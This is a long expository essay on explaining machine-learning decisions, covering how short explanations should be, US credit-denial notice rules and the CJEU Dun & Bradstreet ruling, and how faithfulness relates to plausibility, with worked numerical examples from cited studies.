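The number seven comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which discusses two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a single tone and had to identify which member of a set it was. However large the set, their answers carried only about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to telling about six tones apart without error. In the other, people repeated back a string of unrelated items, such as digits, and managed roughly seven.

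Neither task is much like reading an explanation. A rejected applicant can reread the letter and does not have to recite it. The memory limit also applies to chunks, which are units the person already knows, and people can hold more by grouping items into larger chunks. A lender might list late payments, defaults and the age of the oldest account as three features, while the applicant thinks of all three as "my credit history". A limit of seven chunks therefore doesn't translate into a limit on features. Miller also suspected that the various sevens were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" and had no common cause.

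The lower figure is more relevant to understanding. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measured a task's difficulty by how many variables a person has to relate at the same time, and put the limit for adults at about four. The limit matters when the effect of one feature depends on others. If four yes-or-no features interact freely, there are 16 cases to keep in view. This is a reason to keep the number of interacting features small, although people can also work through a complicated relation in steps. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, a reader can consider them one at a time, and the limit hardly applies.

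The third line of evidence is how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people rarely give or expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, usually ones that are abnormal or that distinguish what happened from what they expected. Someone explaining a house fire mentions the faulty heater and leaves out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. The review supports short explanations, but not necessarily listing the K features with the largest scores, because the top-scoring feature may be as unremarkable as the oxygen. Short answers are also safer in conversation than in a letter, because a dissatisfied listener can ask another question.

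All this makes a list of hundreds of features hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether an explanation should list three features or eight. Experiments that vary explanation length and measure what readers can then do are better evidence on that.

### Four ways to be short

An explanation can be short in several senses, and a method that achieves one may fail at another.

The most familiar kind of short explanation has few non-zero weights. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a model that sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. Their explanation has two weights. The applicant's low debt relative to income subtracts 3 percentage points, and a credit history shorter than ten years adds 11. A reader can see the direction and size of each effect.

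Another kind of short explanation names a small set of features that is enough to produce the output. In a second example from Koriche and colleagues, a model approves a loan, and guaranteeing that result requires fixing six facts about the applicant, including income, citizenship and length of employment. An explanation limited to two facts might be an income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. If 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions are still refused, the explanation has an error of 0.02. The set has no weights, so it would not have shown that the two facts in the interest-rate example have opposite effects.

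Scores can also be concentrated on a few features without any of the others being zero. Suppose that twelve features have scores of 0.50, 0.40 and ten times 0.01. All twelve weights are non-zero, but the top two hold 90% of the total. One way to express this is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives an effective number of features:

1 / (0.50² + 0.40² + 10 × 0.01²) ≈ 2.4

Twelve equal scores would give 12. A method with K = 2 returns two features in both cases because the user chose that number. Only the concentration shows whether the model's behaviour was simple enough for two features to describe.

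Finally, changing a few features may be enough to reverse a decision even if the model uses many. For example, a scorecard might add up points for twenty factors and approve anyone with 600 or more. One applicant has 588 points and would gain 15 if their use of existing credit matched that of a typical approved applicant. That change alone would reverse the decision, although all twenty factors contributed to the score. Somebody with 540 points might need to change four factors. There may also be more than one shortest explanation. If any one of five factors could have supplied the first applicant's missing 12 points, the choice of which one to name is arbitrary.

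### What US lenders have to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* also requires the reasons to be specific, so lenders cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It also forbids lenders that use a scoring system from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, so a lender with five principal reasons would apparently have to give all five. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders that relied on a credit score must list up to four key factors that lowered it,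 or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. That list does not count as a statement of the reasons for the denial.

The commentary also puts fidelity ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The notice is a rationale, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

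These requirements have survived two recent changes. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders owe applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation stayed the same. In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation, mainly by removing the "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral-looking lending policy because it disadvantaged a protected group. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and did not change the section on notices.

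The notices still have the two purposes that Shanklin and colleagues find in the law's history: to discourage direct discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to educate applicants so they can improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records. Both purposes depend on accuracy, and the second also depends on applicants understanding the notice.

### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

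A lender that must give a few principal reasons still needs a way to find them. Nair and colleagues developed the Wells Fargo procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, so that several measures of past borrowing become "credit history". This is chunking in George Miller's sense, and it lets a short notice cover many features.

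The procedure then uses Shapley values to divide the gap in predicted risk between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors. It ranks the factors by their shares, and the notice lists the top k. The procedure measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

To see what this selection assumes, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote it as a test of fidelity. For a notice N that names k factors, the test is

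fidelity(N) = Corr[ s(x) − s(x∖D), |N ∩ D| / k ]

Here s(x) is the applicant's log-odds of default, and D is a group of factors. The tester replaces the values of those factors with the reference values, which gives the altered application x∖D. Corr is the correlation, over many groups D, between the resulting fall in risk and the share of the notice's factors that the tester replaced. Groups that contain very few or nearly all of the factors get the most weight. A notice does well if risk tends to fall further when the tester replaces more of its factors. Among notices of the same length, this test produces exactly the bank's ranking, so anyone defending the ranking has to defend the choice of reference and the weighting of the groups.

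Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval line because the notice explains why the lender refused the application rather than approved it, and because applicants want to know where they fell short of qualifying. Their third reason is that one of the methods accepted in the official commentary compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. This legal reason is weaker than the other two, because the commentary equally accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants.

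The procedure allows a reference near the approval line, but Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. An invented scorecard shows how much the choice of reference can matter. More points are better, and because the points add up, each factor's Shapley share is its shortfall from the reference.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Barely approved applicants | 75th percentile | Shortfall from barely approved | Shortfall from 75th percentile |
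|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 45 | 4 | 25 |
| Credit history | 10 | 22 | 26 | 12 | 16 |
| Use of existing credit | 15 | 19 | 21 | 4 | 6 |

If the notice had room for only one reason, it would list credit history under the first reference and income under the second. Both reasons are accurate about the scorecard, but an applicant who saw "income" might spend years trying to reach a salary that most of the bank's successful borrowers don't need.

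How to treat interactions remains an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the application.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
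|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the bank's maximum score for approval. Using less of their existing credit would be enough for approval, but a clean payment record would not. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

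Ranking the factors by the last column would not solve the problem in general. If the model added the 4 whenever either factor was adverse, correcting just one would change nothing, and neither would appear in the notice. The last column also counts the joint effect twice, so it adds up to 13.5 when the total difference is 9.5. Shapley values avoid both problems. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not specify which approach to use. A bank that uses Shapley shares has to justify treating a principal reason as a large share of responsibility, when an applicant may care more about which correction would help.

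The problem in this example arises partly because the explanation is limited to two reasons. The commentary's advice leaves room for four, which would cover every factor here. Real credit models usually have more than four factors, so the problem can return at K = 4, but a lender has little excuse for giving only two reasons when the applicant could easily read four.

### The European Court's ruling

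European law makes the same two demands, accuracy and brevity, from a different starting point. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked for an explanation, and the Viennese court that handled the dispute saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's answer was wrong. The information it had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

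The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. It also held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, so a company cannot satisfy the duty to explain by handing over the whole model.

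The ruling favours a particular kind of content, though it does not set a number of reasons or endorse an attribution method. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This corresponds to the last of the four kinds of brevity, the few features on which a single decision depends. In the loan example, it would point the applicant to their use of existing credit, which the notice based on Shapley shares left out.

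### What a short list leaves out

Critics of short explanations can point to that applicant, whose notice was accurate about the model but omitted the entry most worth checking. Lenders might also omit reasons deliberately. The fewer reasons a lender has to give, the more easily it can fill the list with harmless ones, and a reader can't tell from the list what is missing.

A lender can reply that it can measure what the list omits and publish the result alongside it. In the loan example, the two named factors account for 5.5 of the 9.5 units that separate the applicant from the reference, so the notice could add that other factors account for 42% of the difference. It could also report the largest improvement available from correcting any single unnamed factor. That figure is 4, higher than for either named factor, which would show the applicant that the list had left out something important.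 Regulation B requires neither number, but both take up only a line. A long list gives readers no comparable help, because they have to decide themselves which entries they can ignore.

A small average error can hide a serious omission. Koriche and colleagues explain the approved loan by income and debt, with an error of 2%. This short explanation omits citizenship, one of the six facts needed to guarantee the approval. Suppose that 2% of the applicants who meet the two conditions are not citizens and that the model rejects all of them. The error is still only 2%, but the explanation leaves out a rule that excludes a whole group. The overall error would not reveal this, so the lender would have to report which applicants the explanation fails for, or test whether changing one omitted feature reverses the decision.

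Someone also has to check the lender's figures. The Viennese court worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could give incorrect information unnoticed. Under the European ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The person can then have a short explanation while an official examines material too long or sensitive to include.

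Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. The applicant with the clerical error could then find it even if the notice did not mention that factor. The data would not show how much the error had mattered, so the applicant would still need a short and accurate list of reasons to know where to start.

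## The case for explanations that agree with human reasons

People who receive an explanation usually have only their own knowledge to compare it with. A rejected applicant who reads "late payments" thinks back over their own bills. A cardiologist who reads that low sodium raised a patient's predicted risk thinks of other patients with low sodium. Even an accurate explanation is of little use to readers who can't connect it with anything they know.

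Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue for a hierarchy in which a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and an intelligible explanation must be plausible. In their example, a model predicts that a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem. A teacher could not make sense of that and would not know how to respond.

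Readers can understand an explanation they find implausible, so plausibility is not a prerequisite for understanding. The crowd workers who saw "Posting" in the newsgroup experiment understood the explanation well enough to reject the classifier. Pinto and Paquette themselves treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, and a reader could hardly notice that problem without understanding the explanation. An explanation does still have to use terms the reader can compare with their own knowledge.

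According to *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation*, clinicians regard a list of a model's most influential features as critical because it lets them compare the model's process with their own judgement. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe this comparison as a form of local plausibility checking, which can help doctors recognise errors and decide when to overrule a model. The researchers showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three kinds of explanation for one prediction about a heart failure patient. Most preferred a SHAP chart. The participants found Anchors, a method that gives a short rule sufficient for the prediction, too superficial.

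An explanation that disagrees with human reasons may have no effect. In the experiment reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding a list of important features to an AI recommendation did not make doctors significantly more likely to follow it. Several participants commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. This is weak evidence that implausibility was the cause, because the researchers also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or that participants may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the explanations. The comments still point to a difficulty for designers, since removing every feature that doctors find implausible would also remove any real pattern that doctors have not yet noticed.

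### Expert knowledge as a check on the system

Plausibility is most useful where experts already know what the right evidence is. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* describes a model that uses electrocardiograms to detect thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. SHAP ranked R-wave voltage and a T-wave pattern among the model's main features, and cardiologists use both signs. The researchers call the match reassuring. If the top feature had been the make of the recording machine, any cardiologist would have recognized a problem.

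Checking an explanation against human reasons tests the model and the explanation together. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sets out the possibilities for a heatmap, an image that highlights the regions behind a decision. A heatmap that looks right may accurately show a model using the right evidence, or it may be faulty and hide the model's use of the wrong evidence. If the heatmap looks wrong, either the model or the heatmap may be at fault, and the viewer cannot tell which by looking at it.

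*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that scores based on prior knowledge penalise an accurate explanation whenever the model's reasons are strange. This is a serious problem for researchers ranking explanation methods. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use the whole system, because a bad model and a bad explanation are both reasons to wait. But an inaccurate explanation can also make a bad model's reasons look plausible, so the hospital needs a separate test of fidelity.

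### How Lundberg and Lee used human judgement

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP used agreement with people's explanations as evidence for the method. Lundberg and Lee explicitly assumed that good explanations of a model should be consistent with explanations from people who understand it. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them rules simple enough to understand completely.

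In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 if the patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Thirty people divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. In the other task, 52 people read about three men who earned a profit in dollars equal to the highest number of questions that any one of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5, and participants divided the credit among them.

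Each symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders. If fever comes first, it adds 5 and the cough then subtracts 3. If the cough comes first, the amounts swap, so each symptom's value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. In the other task, either of the first two men could have secured the first $4, so they share it equally, and only the first man adds the last dollar. The table compares these values with the fall in the output when one input is removed and the others stay.

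| Output explained | Input | Shapley value | Fall if only this input is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness score of 2 | Fever | 1 | −3 |
| | Cough | 1 | −3 |
| Profit of $5 | First man | 3 | 1 |
| | Second man | 2 | 0 |
| | Third man | 0 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee compared the participants' most common answers with the scores from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a neural network. They found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other two.

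The participants knew the model's whole rule, so the design avoids the usual complaint that human judges don't know how the model works. But the task asked them to divide a total among its causes, which is what Shapley values are designed to do. A patient who asked whether they would be better off without the cough would need the last column, which shows that removing it raises the score by 3. The experiment therefore supports a claim about communication, that people expect something like a Shapley value when they see credit divided among inputs. It does not show that SHAP describes a large neural network more accurately than LIME does. Comparing methods with the most common answer also leaves out everyone who answered differently.

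### How researchers score plausibility

Most scoring relies on human rationales, from annotators who have not seen the model. DeYoung and colleagues use the word-by-word precision, recall and F1 described earlier, and add a measure for phrases called intersection over union (IOU):

IOU = words in both phrases / words in either phrase

A phrase in the explanation counts as a match if its IOU with one of the annotator's phrases is above 0.5, so it can still match if it misses a word at the edge.

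An invented review, labelled positive, reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb and the ending moved me". An annotator marks eight words, "the acting is superb" and "the ending moved me". An explanation includes five, "acting is superb", "moved" and "plot".

| Phrase in the explanation | Words shared with the closest marked phrase | Words in either | IOU | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is superb | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
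| moved | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | No |
| plot | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |

One of the explanation's three phrases matches one of the annotator's two, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.40. Counted by word, the same explanation has four of its five words among the annotator's eight, so precision is 0.80, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.62. Phrase matching gives no credit for "moved", arguably the most telling word in its phrase.

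When an attribution scores every word, researchers can measure its agreement with an annotator more finely. They take the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on, and compute precision and recall against the annotator's marked words at each step. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if every marked word scores higher than every unmarked word.

All these measures depend on the annotators' instructions. DeYoung and colleagues note that many human rationales contain enough evidence for the label but not all of it, so an explanation can lose precision by naming good evidence that the annotator did not mark. In one dataset, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the answer was neither, the instructions allowed them to mark words only in the second sentence. An accurate explanation of a model that compares the two sentences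 would score lower on those pairs. Even so, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists such overlap scores as measures of plausibility and suggests that the marked words could serve as "ground-truth explanations", although they show the annotators' reasons rather than the model's.

For photographs, a common method is to draw a box around the object and compute the share of the attribution that falls inside it:

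share inside = Σ |φᵢ| over patches in the box / Σ |φᵢ| over all patches

where φᵢ is the score of patch i. Dembinsky and colleagues class such localisation measures under plausibility. The result needs a comparison with the size of the box. If a husky's box covers 40% of the picture, an attribution spread evenly over the whole picture would score 0.40 without identifying anything.

Finally, researchers can ask people to rate explanations. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with averages between 3.60 and 4.60. The researchers treat these ratings only as a source of hypotheses. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that ratings also vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology, in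 which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. Most of the rest relied on the medical literature.

### Seeking both goals in medical coding

US hospitals attach standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to patients' records, and most insurers require them. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) set out to explain DR-CAML, a neural network that predicts which of 8,922 such codes apply from the text of a discharge summary. They wanted explanations that were faithful to the network and made sense to a clinician.

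Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a simple proxy for the DR-CAML network, with one linear formula over words for each code. They trained it only to reproduce the network's probabilities and didn't use the correct codes. LIME also fits a linear formula, but to altered copies of one input, whereas the proxy was trained on real discharge summaries and covered all of them at once. Restricting the proxy's form made it readable, but nothing in the training rewarded it for using words that a clinician would like.

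On new summaries, the proxy's outputs correlated with DR-CAML's at 0.79, compared with −0.20 for a linear model of the same kind trained on the correct codes. The proxy reproduced the network's yes/no decisions less well, with an F1 of 0.42 pooled across all codes, although its outputs are not true probabilities and the 0.5 cut-off may have suited them badly. These figures compare only outputs, so the proxy may still rely on different words from the network.

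The evidence on plausibility is more limited. In an earlier study, a clinician had rated 14-word extracts from the summaries as informative or not, but the surviving records did not show which model had chosen each extract. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a classifier on the clinician's ratings and used it in place of the clinician. The classifier rated the proxy model's extracts informative for 65 of 99 summaries, compared with 48 for DR-CAML's.

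The classifier that stood in for the clinician agreed with the clinician on 67.2% of extracts it had not seen, but on only 60.6% when it had seen no other extract for the same case. About 42% of the original extracts were informative, so always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the plausible ranges were 39 to 59 for the proxy and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML, which overlap. They conclude that the proxy's explanations are at least as plausible as DR-CAML's, but no clinician rated the new extracts. The study is more valuable for its method, which makes an explanation readable by design and then optimises only its fidelity.

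### People settle for a good story

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, give a different reason for taking plausibility seriously. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's work on sensemaking, the process by which people fit surprising events into a framework they already have. According to Weick, people rarely need an accurate account to carry on. They have too much information to absorb, notice only some of it, and often cannot tell whether their understanding is accurate until they have acted. They look for a coherent story that fits their experience, and stop when they have one.

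Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist using a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The heatmap highlights parts of the lungs, which makes sense, but also the edges of the picture, where markers show how the image was taken. Earlier research had found that real models use these markers as a shortcut. The radiologist might explain away the highlighted edges by deciding that the patient was coughing and could not keep still. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that this example proves the theory.

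If the theory is right, designers cannot avoid plausibility, because readers will turn even an accurate list of features into a story. Kaur and colleagues suggest that, instead of supplying a better story, a system could ask radiologists what they expect the explanation to show before revealing it. It could also show similar patients with different diagnoses, or the features that mattered least, to make users more sceptical. These measures are meant to resist a temptation that Tim Miller identifies in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, his review of how people explain things: if the goal is trust, a simple explanation that people accept may work better than one that is more likely to be true.

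Christian Meske and colleagues go further in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, first released in 2025, arguing that developers and auditors need to know how an algorithm reached its output, while the people who act on the output need to know why it makes sense. A nurse who sees that a patient's age added 0.12 to a dosage recommendation and kidney function added 0.15 still lacks a medical reason for the change. They propose systems, usually based on language models, that would supply such a reason and leave out much of the algorithmic detail.

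Researchers observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. The nurses wanted concrete examples connected to the care of their patients, and none said they wanted to know how the algorithm worked. The group was small, and the researchers did not test whether such explanations improved the nurses' decisions. The experts worried about invented reasons, especially in medicine.

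Meske and colleagues respond by treating fidelity, factual truth and agreement with professional standards as separate requirements that plausibility cannot replace. An explanation may leave out detail, but it may not give reasons that its source does not support. That source is the model when the system explains another model's decision, and medical evidence when the system works alone. In the second case, a nurse could easily mistake the medical justification for the model's reason. For example, poor kidney function may be an excellent reason to change a dose, even if the model that recommended the change was responding to the name of the ward.

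### The objection that plausibility serves persuasion

Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against confusing plausibility with fidelity. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020; journal version 2021), they object to plausibility as a goal in itself. They start from the purposes of explanations among people, who may explain their decisions in order to teach, to let others check their reasoning, to assign blame or to persuade. Someone who receives an explanation from a model wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system designed to be convincing aims at persuasion instead, which conflicts with the recipient's aim above all when the system is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between these aims to that between an innocent mistake and a deliberate lie, and call the pursuit of plausibility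 "an ethical issue".

They illustrate the danger with a two-part system. A selector picks words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. Suppose the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and the system receives this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", but annotators avoid marking it because it would look prejudiced. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which also outputs "negative". The explanation passes the usual test of fidelity and agrees with human reasons, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the result.

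The example is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether selectors in real systems could convey the answer in unexpected ways. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For one system on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The selection therefore contained information about the decision that no reader would think to look for, although this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern.

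Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must be accurate about the model and must also mean to its reader what it means in the model. Readers could take highlighted words for a summary, selected before the decision and sufficient to make it. Or they could take them for evidence in support of a decision already made. The two-part system guarantees neither, because its selector may secretly decide first. Their alternative reverses the order:

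1. The predictor chooses a class from the full text.
2. The selector picks words to support that choice.
3. The predictor reads those words alone, and the system accepts them only if the class stays the same.

The highlighted words are now evidence in a definite sense, and accuracy does not suffer because the decision uses the full text. The third step tests sufficiency, though, and has the same limit as in the spam-filter example. "Disappointed" would pass if it produced "negative" by itself, even when "Iran" drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg state that such evidence need not be complete.

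Defenders of plausibility can accept much of this objection, since it applies mainly when a system is rewarded for being convincing. Wood-Doughty and colleagues rewarded only fidelity and measured plausibility afterwards, so they could report sensible explanations as a result they had not trained for. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading written explanations, notes the warning but keeps plausibility for a narrower purpose. Graders may mark a justification down for citing implausible evidence, without claiming to judge whether the explanation is true. Lundberg and Lee's experiment fits Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement rather well, since it tested whether people who knew the rule would assign the same credit as the method.

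### Whose reasons count

Measuring agreement with human reasons also requires deciding which humans to compare against. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, discuss explanations that language models write for their own outputs, but their criticism applies to any score based on a single human explanation. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. On subjective questions, such as whether a post is hate speech, people with different backgrounds may mark different words, all with good reason. Scoring against a single reference explanation counts one of these views as correct and the rest as errors.

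Their remedy is to collect several valid explanations, check them with experts in the field and record the expertise of the people who judge plausibility. It doesn't settle how to combine the explanations. Suppose one annotator marks only an insult in a post and another marks only a threat. An explanation that names the insult has an F1 of 1 with the first annotator and 0 with the second, for an average of 0.50. One that names both has an F1 of 0.67 with each. The second explanation scores higher if researchers average over annotators, and the first scores higher if they count only the closest match. Averaging suits a platform that has to justify its decision to everyone, while counting the closest match suits a researcher who wants to know whether any reasonable person would have given that reason.

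## Why a faithful explanation can look wrong to people

Even when everyone agrees on what the good reasons are, an explanation may give different ones, either because the model used different evidence from people or because the explanation misdescribes the evidence the model used. Only misdescription is a fault in the explanation. If a model relies on strange evidence, an accurate explanation will look strange, and editing it to look sensible would make it inaccurate.

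Plausibility scores combine the gap between the explanation and the model with the gap between the model and what people expect. According to earlier work cited by Nauta and colleagues, the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the algorithm that draws it.

### A classifier trained on ten letters

The gap between people and a model is clearest when the model has learned its task poorly. Suppose a company trains a classifier on ten labelled letters to separate complaints from the rest of its post. The word "refund" is a real cue, appearing in 90% of complaints and 10% of other letters. The vocabulary also contains 5,000 words unrelated to complaints, each of which appears in any given letter with probability one half.

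An irrelevant word matches the label of one letter half the time, so it matches all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The expected number of irrelevant words that match all ten is

5,000 / 1,024 ≈ 4.9

About five irrelevant words, say "Tuesday", "blue", "enclosed", "garden" and "seven", will therefore appear in every complaint and in no other letter. The probability that "refund" will do the same is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So "Tuesday" fits the training letters better than "refund" more often than not.

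Suppose the classifier keeps every word that fits all ten letters and scores a new letter by the share of those words it contains. "Refund" is probably not among them. If it isn't, the classifier is right about all ten training letters and about half of the new ones. A faithful explanation of its output then lists "Tuesday", "blue" and the other three words with equal weights. If an annotator marked only "refund", this explanation has an F1 of 0. An explanation that listed only "refund" would have an F1 of 1, even though deleting that word from the letter would not change the classifier's score.

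If "refund" does fit all ten letters, the classifier uses six words with equal weights. With ties settled by a coin flip, it gets 62.5% of new letters right, while a classifier using only "refund" would get 90%. A complete explanation includes the right word but gives it only a sixth of the weight. An explanation limited to two words, chosen at random from the six, includes "refund" one time in three.

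More letters would solve the problem. The table shows how many irrelevant words are expected to do at least as well as "refund" when "refund" makes its typical number of errors.

| Training letters | Typical errors by "refund" | Irrelevant words expected to do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 54 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.0005 |

With 40 letters, a classifier that chose the word that predicted the labels with the fewest errors would almost always choose "refund", and the same explanation method would give a sensible explanation. But more data from the same source would not have removed a shortcut like the snow behind the wolves or the headers in the newsgroup messages, because the reason those features fit the labels persists in every new sample.

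### Four combinations of model and explanation

Wang and Wang's *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* combines the two gaps into four cases and gives the plausibility score expected in each.

| Evidence the model uses | Explanation | Expected plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Faithful | High |
| Sensible | Unfaithful | Low |
| Strange | Faithful | Low |
| Strange | Unfaithful | Uncertain |

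The explanation that lists "Tuesday" belongs in the third row, and its low score is due to a flaw in the model. The second row is slightly oversimplified, because an unfaithful explanation of a sensible model can also score well. For example, Wang and Wang note that an edge detector, which outlines the objects in any picture without using a model, can produce a convincing heatmap.

They illustrate the third row with untrained image classifiers, whose weights were still random. They altered each photograph very slightly, in whatever direction raised the network's score for the correct class. This is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which makes similar changes to cause an error. The photographs looked the same to people, but the networks now classified many of them correctly.

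| Network | Untrained, original photographs | Untrained, altered photographs | Trained, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.09% | 64.7% | 52.6% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10% | 99.96% | 72.2% |
| MnasNet | 0.11% | 64.6% | 71.7% |

The untrained networks had not learned to recognise anything, since the alterations supplied the correct answers. Wang and Wang then drew heatmaps for VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method. The heatmaps highlighted the objects precisely for the trained network but not for the untrained one. A viewer who saw only the untrained network's correct answer and odd heatmap would probably blame Grad-CAM, but an untrained network has no concept of an object for the heatmap to reveal. The odd heatmaps are therefore no evidence against Grad-CAM, though the experiment does not establish that Grad-CAM was accurate about the untrained network.

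Wang and Wang's other demonstration uses a model whose workings are fully known, a sparse linear classifier of handwritten digits. Its exact attribution is each pixel's weight times the pixel's value. They scored this attribution with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. They then changed the weights of the top-left corner pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game result fell from 100% to 0%.

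This example is weaker evidence against plausibility tests than it first appears. The corner pixel raises all ten scores equally, so it doesn't affect which digit the classifier chooses. If the classifier converted its scores into probabilities with a softmax, the pixel wouldn't affect those either, and an attribution of the probability would give it zero. A person who objected that the corner had nothing to do with choosing a 7 would be right. The attribution is accurate for the raw score for 7, but that score isn't what most readers want explained.

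### Questions cut to two words

Accurate models can also rely on evidence that makes no sense to people. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this with a procedure they called input reduction. They defined the importance of a word as the fall in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

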